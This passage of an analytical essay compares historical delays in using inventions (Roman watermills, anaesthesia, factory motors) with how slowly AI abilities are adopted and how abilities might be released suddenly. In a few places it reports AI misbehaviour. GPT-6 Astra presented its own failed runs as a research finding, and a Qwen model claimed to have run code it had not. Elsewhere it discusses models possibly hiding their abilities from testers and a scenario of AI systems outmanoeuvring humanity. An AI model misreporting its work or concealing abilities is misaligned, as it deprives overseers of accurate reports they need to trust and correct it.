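Researchers have worked out when the Barbegal wheels were turning. While the mill ran, the hard water left layers of limescale on the wooden parts, and pieces of this crust survived after the wood rotted. *The second century CE Roman watermills of Barbegal* (2018) reports that chemical changes between the layers show that the mill regularly stopped for several months. The stops make it unlikely that the mill supplied Arles with its daily flour, as people had assumed. It may have made flour for ship's biscuit, which keeps for a long time.

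Other mills operated in Rome itself. The Mills Archive's *The application of animal and water power* describes a group on the Janiculum Hill and a pair in the basement of the Baths of Caracalla. In *Machines, power and the ancient economy*, the archaeologist Andrew Wilson concludes that people were using water power widely by the first century AD, for various purposes including mining.

There may still have been a delay, but a much shorter one than Bloch thought. The Oxford project notes that historians have now traced written evidence of water mills back to the third century BC, so the mills may have taken two or three centuries to become common. It is also unclear how much of their grain the Romans ground in water mills rather than by hand or with animals.

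The mills also help explain why nobody developed Hero's sphere. A well-made wheel about two metres across, with 140 litres of water a second falling onto it, could deliver around 2,000 watts without fuel. A Roman who wanted turning power and lived near a suitable stream could already use a far better machine.

Bloch and Finley took a lack of records to mean a lack of use, and people could easily make the same mistake with AI. Most conversations with a model are private, so people may use an ability every day even if it never appears in published examples.

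### Anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is a better example of a useful discovery that people neglected. In 1799 Humphry Davy, a young chemist in Bristol, began inhaling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and noticed that it eased the pain of an inflamed gum. In an 1800 book, he wrote that the gas seemed "capable of destroying physical pain" and might be useful in operations without much bleeding. But neither Davy nor surgeons followed this up. For the next four decades, people inhaled the gas mostly for fun, at parties and travelling shows.

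Ether was available too. Chemists had been making it since the sixteenth century, and in 1818 a London scientific journal reported that breathing its vapour had much the same effects as nitrous oxide.

In Japan, the surgeon Hanaoka Seishu developed his own anaesthetic, a drink made from several plants, including thorn apple and aconite. On 13 October 1804 he used it to make a 60-year-old woman unconscious before removing a tumour from her breast. He later performed more than 150 operations for breast cancer. But Hanaoka had his students swear to keep his methods secret, and Japan allowed very little contact with the West. His method worked for decades without influencing European or American surgeons.

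Danger explains part of the delay. Aconite is a deadly poison, and Hanaoka's patients took hours to fall asleep and many more to wake up. Nitrous oxide is too weak for most major surgery. Keeping half of patients still during an incision would require a concentration of about 104% at normal air pressure, which is impossible, and breathing the pure gas for long would suffocate the patient. Davy's suggestion could have worked for pulling teeth but not reliably for amputating a leg.

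Ether has no such limit, because a concentration of about 2% has the same effect. An overdose could kill, and ether caught fire easily, but surgeons were used to great risks. Amputations often killed a quarter of patients or more. The danger therefore can't explain why nobody tried ether in surgery until the 1840s.

Professional habit probably mattered more. Surgeons had trained themselves to work extremely fast, and many regarded pain as an unavoidable part of an operation. In 1839 the leading French surgeon Alfred Velpeau dismissed the hope of avoiding it as a chimera. But most surgeons adopted ether quickly when it arrived, so habit seems to have kept them from looking for an anaesthetic more than from accepting one.

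Patients had the strongest motive, but they didn't know that painless surgery was possible. Surgeons had less to gain, because they rarely operated and most of their patients were desperate enough to go through with surgery despite the pain. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston recorded only 333 operations between 1821 and 1846, or about one a month. Dentists could lose business over pain, because someone with a bad tooth could put off the visit or go to a competitor.

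Dentists brought anaesthesia to public attention. In December 1844 Horace Wells, a dentist in Connecticut, went to a laughing gas show and saw a man injure his leg without seeming to notice. The next day Wells inhaled the gas and had one of his own teeth pulled. He demonstrated the gas in Boston a few weeks later, but the patient cried out and the audience jeered.

William Morton, Wells's former business partner, sold false teeth that required him to pull the old roots first. Painless extraction would bring him more customers, so he began experimenting with ether. On 16 October 1846 he gave it to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while the surgeon John Collins Warren removed a tumour from the man's neck. The patient lay quiet, and the watching surgeons could see that the ether worked.

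Crawford Long, a doctor in rural Georgia, used ether in surgery before Morton did. He removed a tumour from a patient under ether in March 1842 but didn't publish his results until 1849. Like the AI Dungeon players who got GPT-3 to do arithmetic, he had a working method well before most people who could have used it heard about it.

News of Morton's demonstration spread about as fast as ships could carry it. It reached England in mid-December, and on 21 December Robert Liston amputated a leg under ether in London. Surgeons were using ether in Paris by the end of the year, in Germany, Austria and Russia by February 1847, and in Australia by June. In November 1847 the Scottish doctor James Young Simpson introduced chloroform, which patients found more pleasant to breathe.

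Anaesthesia could spread so quickly because the things it needed were already in place. Pharmacists sold ether, and doctors could give it with a simple inhaler or even a folded cloth. Surgeons could keep their instruments and most of their skills. Even so, the historian Martin Pernick found that surgeons at Pennsylvania Hospital still performed roughly a third of major limb amputations without anaesthesia between 1853 and 1862. Some doctors thought that it was too risky for certain patients or that pain helped them recover.

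The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Morton's demonstration came 46 years after Davy's suggestion, but Davy's gas was too weak for most surgery. Long's operation came 24 years after the 1818 report on ether, and Morton's demonstration came 28 years after it. For most of that time, the main thing missing was somebody with a reason to try ether and a way to convince others.

### Whether premodern cases count as evidence

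Hero, the Mesoamericans and the Romans lived in societies very different from modern ones, and some people doubt that such cases can say much about modern technology. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas argues that researchers should admit them. He considers five ways to decide which societies were technological enough to count, and finds that none draws a defensible line:

- They built famous monuments.
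- They left lasting works of art.
- They treated people well.
- They survived when their rivals didn't.
- They helped bring about the industrial revolution.

Some of these tests depend on which evidence happens to survive. Maas's example is the wooden towers in Peshawar, perhaps 120 to 210 metres tall, which burned down after lightning strikes and left little trace. The Roman water mills were overlooked partly for the same reason.

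Maas takes the industrial revolution test most seriously. But historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so they can't agree on which earlier societies were on the way to it. Roman coal mining matters most if cheap coal was decisive, but hardly matters if printing was. Maas also sees an advantage in older cases, because where change was slow, researchers may be able to follow the effects of one technology before the next one arrives. He accepts, though, that people can usually learn more from recent societies that resemble their own.

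The economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes, argued that an "economic force field" guides technical change under capitalism, making its path easier to explain than in ancient China or Rome. A modern company that ignored a useful machine for years, as a Roman landowner could, might lose its customers to a competitor. If he is right, we can infer little from long waits in the ancient world about how long an AI ability could stay unused today. Maas responds by citing the historian Peter Perdue, who argued that farming societies before the industrial revolution were far from static and that the break between them and industrial societies was less sharp than people assume.

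Heilbroner's objection is strongest where an invention went unused because nobody had a reason to use it. It is weaker where a physical part was missing, because a cart needs something to pull it in any economy. Anaesthesia was delayed for several decades even though Britain and the United States were already competitive, commercial societies in the early nineteenth century. Competition did help to end the delay, because dentists could make money from painless extractions.

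## Slow adoption of known technology: factory motors and AI at work

Ether spread within weeks because surgeons could keep working much as before. Factory owners all knew about the electric motor but took about 40 years to get its full benefit, because they had to rebuild their factories around it. Most statistics on how little people use AI also concern known abilities, so the motor is a closer comparison than Hero's sphere.

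The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". Computers had filled American offices, yet productivity was growing slowly. David argued that someone in 1900 could have been just as puzzled about electricity. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first ran machines on it the following year. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, gives figures for what happened next in American manufacturing:

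| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | About half | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 |

### Why one large motor gained little

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines below, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

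The first factories to use electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but it still had the drawbacks of the shafts. Turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power in a typical factory, and the machines had to stand where the shafts allowed.

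Owners also could not save much money by using less energy. Fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so cutting the coal bill by a quarter would lower the total cost by less than 1%. In large factories, steam was often cheaper than electricity. The early buyers were mainly printers and makers of cloth and clothing, who valued clean, steady power.

### Why a motor on each machine gained more

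In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off a group that wasn't in use, which typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. A few owners went further and put a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. As Devine explains, this removed the shafts altogether and so allowed a series of other changes:

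1. Machines could stand anywhere, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work and spend less time moving materials.
2. With no belts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts to any area of the factory.
3. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafts, so builders could use lighter and cheaper structures.
4. Managers could move one machine without disturbing the others, so they could keep improving the layout.

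After switching to electric motors, the US Government Printing Office added 40 presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same space, machines and workers. These reports came from owners who had chosen to buy motors and were pleased with them, so the average gain was probably smaller. But even a 5% gain in output would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

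Owners still had good reasons to wait. Motors built before 1885 usually produced less than one horsepower, too little for most machines. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while the machines in a group rarely peaked at the same time. David added that many owners had buildings and steam engines with years of use left in them. Getting the full benefit required a new factory, which often wasn't worth the cost until the old one wore out. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used its long shafts until 1962.

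So people spent part of the 40 years improving the motor and making electricity cheaper, and the rest replacing old factories and learning to design new ones.

### How much of the productivity record this explains

Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturing output rose by 64%, while hours worked fell by 5% and capital rose by only 8%. Output per hour grew by about 5.6% a year, compared with 1.2% over the previous two decades. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the growth of electric motors.

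Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, as one would expect if they all benefited from the same technology. But they had other things in common. The United States restricted immigration in the 1920s, which made labour scarcer and gave owners more reason to save it. Assembly lines and new management methods were also spreading, and an owner who built a new factory might adopt them along with electric motors, which makes their effects hard to separate.

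The electric share is also an imperfect measure of how far factories had changed, because it includes both motors on individual machines and large motors turning the old shafts. Unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor, needs more motor capacity for the same work, so the rise to 78% overstates the increase in work done by electricity.

Other economists question whether there was a puzzle about computers. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimated how much steam, electricity and computers each added to economic growth, counting both investment in the new equipment and gains in efficiency, and found that computers were already making a relatively large contribution before 1995. Crafts suggests the real puzzle is why economists expected more from them so soon.

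David's account of the factories is convincing even if electrification explains less of the 1920s boom than he thought. But it doesn't show that every important technology will have a long delay followed by a surge.

### How much people use AI

In OpenAI's January 2026 figures, heavy subscribers used seven times as much reasoning as typical subscribers, but a little under three times as much per message, so much of the gap seems to come from heavy users sending more messages. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber. They know the product unusually well, but their jobs also suit it.

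The differences between countries are hard to interpret. Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the most reasoning on average, more than those in many richer countries. As OpenAI notes, $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people there may subscribe only if they expect to use the product heavily.

OpenAI's Sarah Friar wrote in January that experience was closing the overhang, according to Fortune. But OpenAI later reported that the top tenth of its business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap may have grown mostly because some firms started using agents, which produce far more text than a chat does. By June, OpenAI's programming agent Codex accounted for 64% of the tokens business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT.

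Independent figures vary widely because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several, including a McKinsey survey and payment records from the financial company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives recent totals from that survey.

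| Source | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Organisations that regularly use AI in at least one part of their work | Nearly 90% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025–January 2026 | Firms that currently use AI | 69% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in its data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| US Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | US businesses that used AI for any purpose in the previous two weeks | 24.6% |

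More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so its figure is weak evidence about small businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp result as more than half of all businesses, but firms that use Ramp may differ from others. The Census figure is probably the best guide to the typical American business.

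Use is rising quickly on the Census measure too, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% less than a year later. Earlier figures aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods and services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share on that narrower question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. Large firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives a rate of 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Large firms have more money to spend on new systems, but they also have more departments where somebody might be using one.

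All these figures count firms that use AI once a fortnight the same as firms that have reorganised their work around AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if every hour of use saved them another hour of work, they would save less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

About 89% of the executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. If all the firms that reported a productivity effect use AI, then about one in six AI-using firms reported one. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

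The Census Bureau has found much the same for jobs. In its survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported no effect on their total employment, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases.

### Whether the models or the organisations are holding things back

Ethan Mollick thinks existing models could do far more than they do now. In September 2026 he wrote that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were enough to transform large parts of the economy and could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". Mollick had one of them turn *Zork*, a 1977 text adventure, into a 3D action game. The other reconstructed the library of the novelist Umberto Eco from videos, photographs and catalogues. It identified about 5,000 books and placed them among 27,000 shelf spaces, marking each one as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick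 estimates that either project would have taken people weeks.

These examples are impressive, but Mollick chose the projects, knew the subjects well enough to spot mistakes, and asked for new versions when he was dissatisfied. He says such knowledge lets people get more out of AI. A firm that wants similar results therefore needs an expert with time to spare, who complements AI as a well-designed factory complemented motors. Mistakes also matter less in a game or a virtual library than in a tax return.

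Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates four stages: researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and use spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a much better model may do little to speed up the last two. Firms have to change how they divide up work, train staff and assign responsibility, and be especially careful where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

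AI has some advantages over the electric motor. A firm can start using a chatbot without a new building, and a model can help write the software that connects it to the firm's records. The rapid rise in the Census figures suggests that the first use of AI will spread much faster than motors did. But the Census counts firms that use any AI, while the electric share measured how much of the factories' machinery had switched to electricity. A fair comparison would use the share of work that people do with AI, which the 1.5 hours a week suggests is still small.

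Both sides agree that people make little use of current models. Mollick thinks the models already have the abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how slowly organisations change. Neither explanation is complete if the models can do a task sometimes but not reliably.

### Whether the ability is reliable enough to use

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for his essay with Kapoor. The models answered 165 GAIA questions, which involve browsing and reading files, and handled 26 requests from simulated airline customers. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and asked the models how confident they were.

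One of their measures is outcome consistency:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the model always completes it or always fails it, because in both cases the user knows what to expect. It scores 0 if the model completes it half the time, and only 0.36 if the model completes it four times out of five.

Consistency was low for all the models, and small models often matched or beat large ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline requests and almost none on GAIA. Many models still did worse when a request was reworded. The models had become better at estimating their general chance of success, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying their wrong answers.

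The overall score may make progress look slower than it was. It leaves out safety, and newer models much less often broke rules, such as the one against changing a booking without permission. Most models already handled failing tools well, which left little room for improvement. Rabanser and colleagues also used only two tests, with one scaffold for each, and a different scaffold can change a model's performance considerably.

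Whether an unreliable model is worth using depends on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a task takes a person H minutes, checking the model's attempt takes C minutes, and the attempt is acceptable with probability p. If the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch, then

expected time with the model = C + (1 − p) × H

Using a model saves time on average only if checking its work (C) takes less time than the model's success rate (p) multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task (H). For a one-hour task and a model that succeeds 65% of the time, checking has to take less than 39 minutes. A programmer can often run a test in seconds, but someone checking a legal argument may have to read all the sources.

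The cost of mistakes matters more when nobody checks the work. An agent that saves $5 of staff time per request but gets one in ten wrong, at an average cost of $60 per mistake, loses the firm an average of $1 per request. Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish between a model that assists a person and one that works alone. They point out that programmers widely use AI assistants despite the assistants' mistakes, because a person reviews the code.

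The research organisation Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person.

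A busy reader could easily miss some of the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the finished report might have believed it.

In the second round (November 2026), none of six models met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

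No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Once Fable 5.1 could make acceptable basic charts, Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. A test that drops every task the models can do will always make them look unable to replace anyone. The rise from 65% for Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2 also suggests rapid progress, unless the tasks or the grading changed between rounds.

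Epoch's results are compatible with Mollick's experience, because he guided the models, while Epoch tested whether they could do the work alone. Work that meets 82% of the requirements can save an expert a lot of time. But the firm still has to pay the expert, and it may save nothing if finding the mistakes takes as long as doing the work. For many tasks, then, light use of AI is sensible because the models still lack the reliability to do them alone.

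Patterns of AI use should differ depending on whether slow organisations or unreliable models are the main obstacle to adoption. If the main obstacle is old habits and systems, new firms should use AI more, just as new factories were the first to do without shafts. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use in younger firms, although these may also be in industries where AI is more useful. If the main obstacle is unreliability, use should be heaviest where people can easily check the output. The large share of tokens that goes to programming fits this explanation, but programmers are also unusually quick to try new software. A better test would compare tasks within the same firms to see whether use rises soon after a model becomes dependable at a task or only after the firm reorganises the work.

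## Whether unused ability could be released suddenly

Rebuilding a factory takes years, but someone who finds a better prompt can post it online the same afternoon. If current models have many abilities that nobody has found, a few discoveries could change what AI can do before anyone trains a new model. People disagree about how much ability is left to find and whether people would find it gradually or all at once.

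### The 2025 argument about how much is left

Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI safety company Conjecture, published the essay *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad* in 2025. He argued that companies have to choose between studying their current models and training better ones, and that competition makes them choose training. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after OpenAI released it. Alfour expects the same of newer models, because companies move on before anyone has studied them thoroughly.

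Alfour worries about this because many safety plans rely on red lines, which are levels of ability at which a company or government promises to act. Suppose a company promises tighter security once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. Its testers record 40%, but a year later somebody builds a scaffold with which the same weights score 70%, so the model had been over the line all along without anyone knowing. He thinks people will overestimate the safety of models unless today's testers are better at elicitation than the engineers of two, five or ten years from now.

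In the most detailed reply, a commenter guessed that the elicitation gap had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning now brings out much of what users once found by trial and error, at least on the kinds of task that companies train for. Models may still underperform on messier work that is hard to score, such as negotiation, but the commenter suggested a way to estimate an upper limit on that gap. If a model completes 80% of day-long programming tasks and 30% of day-long office tasks, a cautious tester can assume that better elicitation would raise the second figure to 80%.

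The same commenter thought that spending very heavily on computing time might show what ordinary models would do 6 to 12 months later, though at an impractical cost. Figures from the UK's AI Security Institute allow a rough check. When the institute gave the best models 20 times as many tokens, their time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. If ordinary progress doubles the horizon every five months, the extra tokens were equivalent to about 14 months of progress. The estimate of 6 to 12 months therefore looks reasonable, or slightly low, for work that an agent can check as it goes. It would be far too high for the institute's medical conversations, where extra computing time added almost nothing.

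High costs may not last, either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls fast. If the price fell tenfold each year, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two years. Abilities that only the richest users can afford now would then reach everyone else over a few years.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the commenter was overconfident. He argued that companies could already be spending their computing time sensibly and still have much more to gain from it. He also suggested that the gap might be growing, because current elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system and may get worse gradually. Most people expect such a failure only if a model deliberately hides what it can do, but Krueger doubts that hiding is all-or-nothing or that testers would always recognise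 it. He called this a new argument that he didn't hold strongly, and offered no measurements to support it.

Nina Panickssery thought there was no substantial gap between what current models do and what they could do with better elicitation. She asked for a useful counterexample that didn't require enormous spending on computing time. In her experience, models fail at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because their thinking is shallow, and a scaffold can only partly make up for that. She added that the perfect prompt for a task often contains a lot of human thought, so the model deserves less credit for the success.

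Alfour replied that her failure to think of an example was weak evidence, since people know far more about using models than they did three years earlier and will probably learn as much again. He has a point, but by that reasoning almost no evidence could count against his claim. Another commenter proposed a better test, which is whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people elicited them as well as possible. Results on scaffolds partly answer this. A different scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a gain that people might have credited to a newer model. But METR's work on GPT-4 improved it far less than OpenAI's post-training did.

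The participants also disagreed about Project Vend, in which Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop. One blamed its many mistakes on poor elicitation, saying that companies put much more work into programming agents than into shopkeeping ones. In its report on the second phase, Anthropic agreed that a lack of scaffolding had probably hurt Claudius. It improved the web search and browser and added a "CEO". To confirm this explanation, someone would have to make those changes without also changing the model.

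The commenters who doubt that the gap is large have the stronger case on tasks that companies can score automatically, because companies have a strong incentive to train models for those tasks. Their case is weaker for tasks that nobody has set up a way to score, and weaker still for tasks that nobody has thought of.

### One missing component

A large jump might also come from adding a single missing ability. Current models know about more subjects than any person, can work with far more text at once, and write much faster. If they lack only one ability needed for independent research, the first system to gain it would have all these other advantages from the start, whereas a human researcher spends decades acquiring knowledge. The missing ability might be learning from experience, since current models, even with plenty of notes, still approach each job like someone on their first day. Some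 people fear that such a system could go from a laboratory prototype to the most capable agent in the world within days. Governments would also find the jump hard to predict, because one researcher's idea is much less visible than a huge training run.

The ingredient itself would be an absent ability, in the sense used here, but it would make many existing ones far more useful. For example, a project might need five skills and move at the speed of the slowest. If an AI system works at ten times human speed in four of them and at a tenth of human speed in the fifth, the project runs at a tenth of human speed. Raising the fifth skill to the level of the others would make the project a hundred times faster, but if that skill doubled in speed every six months, this would take more than three years. The unused skills determine how large the change is, but how suddenly it happens depends on how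 quickly the missing skill improves.

New AI methods have usually started out weak. OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning models by November 2023, about ten months before it released the first one. Companies also tend to try an idea on small models before they spend heavily on it. One person who raised these points still saw a roughly 10% chance that a breakthrough would lead to very powerful AI within about a month, and about a 40% chance of a slower version, in which methods invented within the previous year make progress much faster for a while.

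Reasoning training is the best recent example of a missing component arriving. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at its effect on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The industry's best score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for this acceleration. Anthropic's models did not accelerate similarly until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

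nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from reasoning training, about a year apart. Many people instead credit Anthropic's acceleration to programming agents that help develop the next model, and the data are too sparse to rule this out. On either account, scores rose faster from then on but didn't leap. One case can't show that every missing component would behave this way, and an index of test scores might miss a sudden change in what people can use a model for.

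### How AI abilities differ from inventions

Most inventions didn't cause sudden jumps either, and Heninger found little sign of rapid catch-up growth after pauses in other technologies. But AI abilities differ from machines in ways that could make their release much faster.

The most obvious difference is the cost of copying. Every Newcomen engine needed its own cylinder, boiler and beam, while a prompt can be copied for free and an adapter from light fine-tuning is a small file. Companies can also run many copies of the model itself on the computers that trained it, which *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* calls a deployment overhang. It cites a scenario by the writer Holden Karnofsky in which a swarm of human-level AI systems outmanoeuvres humanity. The more computing time each copy needs, the smaller that swarm would be. Training methods spread more slowly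 than prompts because competitors have to work out the details and pay for the training. If nostalgebraist is right, reasoning training took about a year to have its full effect at a second leading company.

Far more people can also look for unused abilities in AI models. Few engineers in Hero's time could have built his sphere, let alone improved it, but millions of people can type an unusual request into a chatbot. Most users, however, want help with the same kinds of writing, programming and homework, so an extra million may mostly repeat what others have already tried.

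A discovery benefits the person who makes it quickly when it solves a problem they already have. An accountant who finds that a model can reconcile two ledgers saves an afternoon's work that day, whereas a dentist had to experiment with a dangerous gas before he could profit from painless extractions. Developers have less reason to look for uses of an old model, because a new one usually earns them more. Criminals have plenty of reason to look for harmful uses but no reason to publish them, so outsiders may not learn that somebody has found one.

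AI most resembles older technologies in its dependence on physical complements. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the World Wide Web's rapid rise from obscure standard to household name in the 1990s to ingredients that were already in place. Many homes and offices had computers, and many of those computers had modems for email and services such as AOL. An AI ability that needs only a browser and a rented computer could spread in the same way, but one that needs laboratories, robots or reorganised workplaces could take as long as the factory motor did.

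Unlike the older inventions, AI systems can also search for uses themselves. An agent can try thousands of prompts and scaffolds overnight. Results so far are mixed. Automated search found prompts that made a Qwen model claim to have run code that it hadn't, but Claude Fable 5 failed to fix the main faults in a research scaffold. Such a search also needs a way to recognise success, so it works much better for a program that has to pass a test than for a diplomatic strategy.

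These differences suggest that people will probably find most AI abilities much sooner than inventors found most machines. They give less reason to expect quick adoption where the work involves physical equipment or other people's habits.

### A simple model of the wait

A small calculation shows how strongly the number of attempts affects the wait. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of revealing a certain ability, and people make N independent attempts a year. Then

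expected wait = 1 ÷ (p × N) years

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 1,000, and a handful of inventors make ten attempts a year between them, the expected wait is a century. At ten thousand attempts a day, it is 2.4 hours. All the numbers here are invented, but the table shows how widely the wait can vary.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts a year | 10,000 attempts a day | 10 million attempts a day |
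|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 years | 2.4 hours | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 years | 100 days | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 million years | 274 years | 100 days |

The model also shows when many discoveries would come together. Suppose a model has 100 undiscovered abilities with a p between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, another 100 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on. After a million attempts, people will have found most of the abilities with a p above 1 in a million. Finding the next 100 would take about ten times as many attempts in total. If people make attempts at a steady rate, discoveries therefore become rarer. After a year of searching, another year would reveal only about 30 more abilities.

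Now suppose that at the end of the first year somebody automates the search and makes it a thousand times faster. Finding the next 100 abilities would take about three days, and finding the 100 after that would take about a month. On this model, a sudden release requires a large stock of undiscovered ability and either a jump in the number of attempts or a new complement that makes many attempts succeed that would previously have failed.

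Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the wait much longer. GPT-4o had been public for six months, with a huge number of users, before anyone reported that repeating the game so far improved its chess. Most of those users never tried to play chess with it, and those who did mostly asked for moves in the ordinary way. N should therefore count only attempts of roughly the right kind. If nobody makes any, the ability will stay undiscovered, however many people use the model for other things.

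Somebody also has to notice the success. If users recognise only 1 success in 100, the wait grows from 2.4 hours to ten days. The share they recognise might be far lower for results that only a specialist can judge. If an ability needs a tool that doesn't exist yet, p is zero until somebody builds the tool. The abilities that stay dormant for long should therefore mostly be ones that nobody tries to use, that nobody recognises, or that need a tool that doesn't exist yet.

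The model also gives some support to Alfour's complaint about companies moving on. If users would take a year on average to find an ability, but switch to a newer AI model after six months, they have only about a 39% chance of finding it before they switch.

### What a pause would do

If governments or companies paused the training of more powerful models, people would have time to search the existing ones thoroughly for unused abilities. Thousands of researchers spent years working with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and by the end they had a good idea of what it could do. Developers now replace their best models within months. During a pause, more people would study the existing models, and firms would have longer to reorganise around abilities they already knew about. Unused ability would then come out gradually, and safety tests would have fewer undiscovered abilities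 to miss.

But a pause in training wouldn't stop AI from becoming more capable. Chip makers began putting several processors on one chip in the 2000s, after single processors stopped getting much faster. Similarly, a ban on new training would push talented engineers to work on prompts, scaffolds and, if the rules allowed it, fine-tuning. Alfour expects that people may start to notice the overhang only after such a pause, and hopes that by then they will have ways to withdraw models that prove too dangerous.

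The usual objection to a pause is that computing power would build up and make the next advance more abrupt. If the amount available for a training run tripled every year and developers couldn't use it for three years, the first run afterwards could be 27 times larger than the last one before the pause. Society would then face in one step a change that would otherwise have come in several. On the same assumptions, though, AI would be no further ahead at the end of the pause than it would have been without one, and governments could make the change less abrupt by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs.

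The assumption that computing power would keep tripling is doubtful as well. Companies are building so many chips, data centres and power plants in large part because AI is progressing rapidly, so a pause might slow this down. People would still need chips to run existing models, but demand would probably be lower than if developers were also racing to train new ones. Any argument against a pause that relies on computing power should be based on comparing the stock of chips after a pause with the stock after several years of racing, which could easily be larger.

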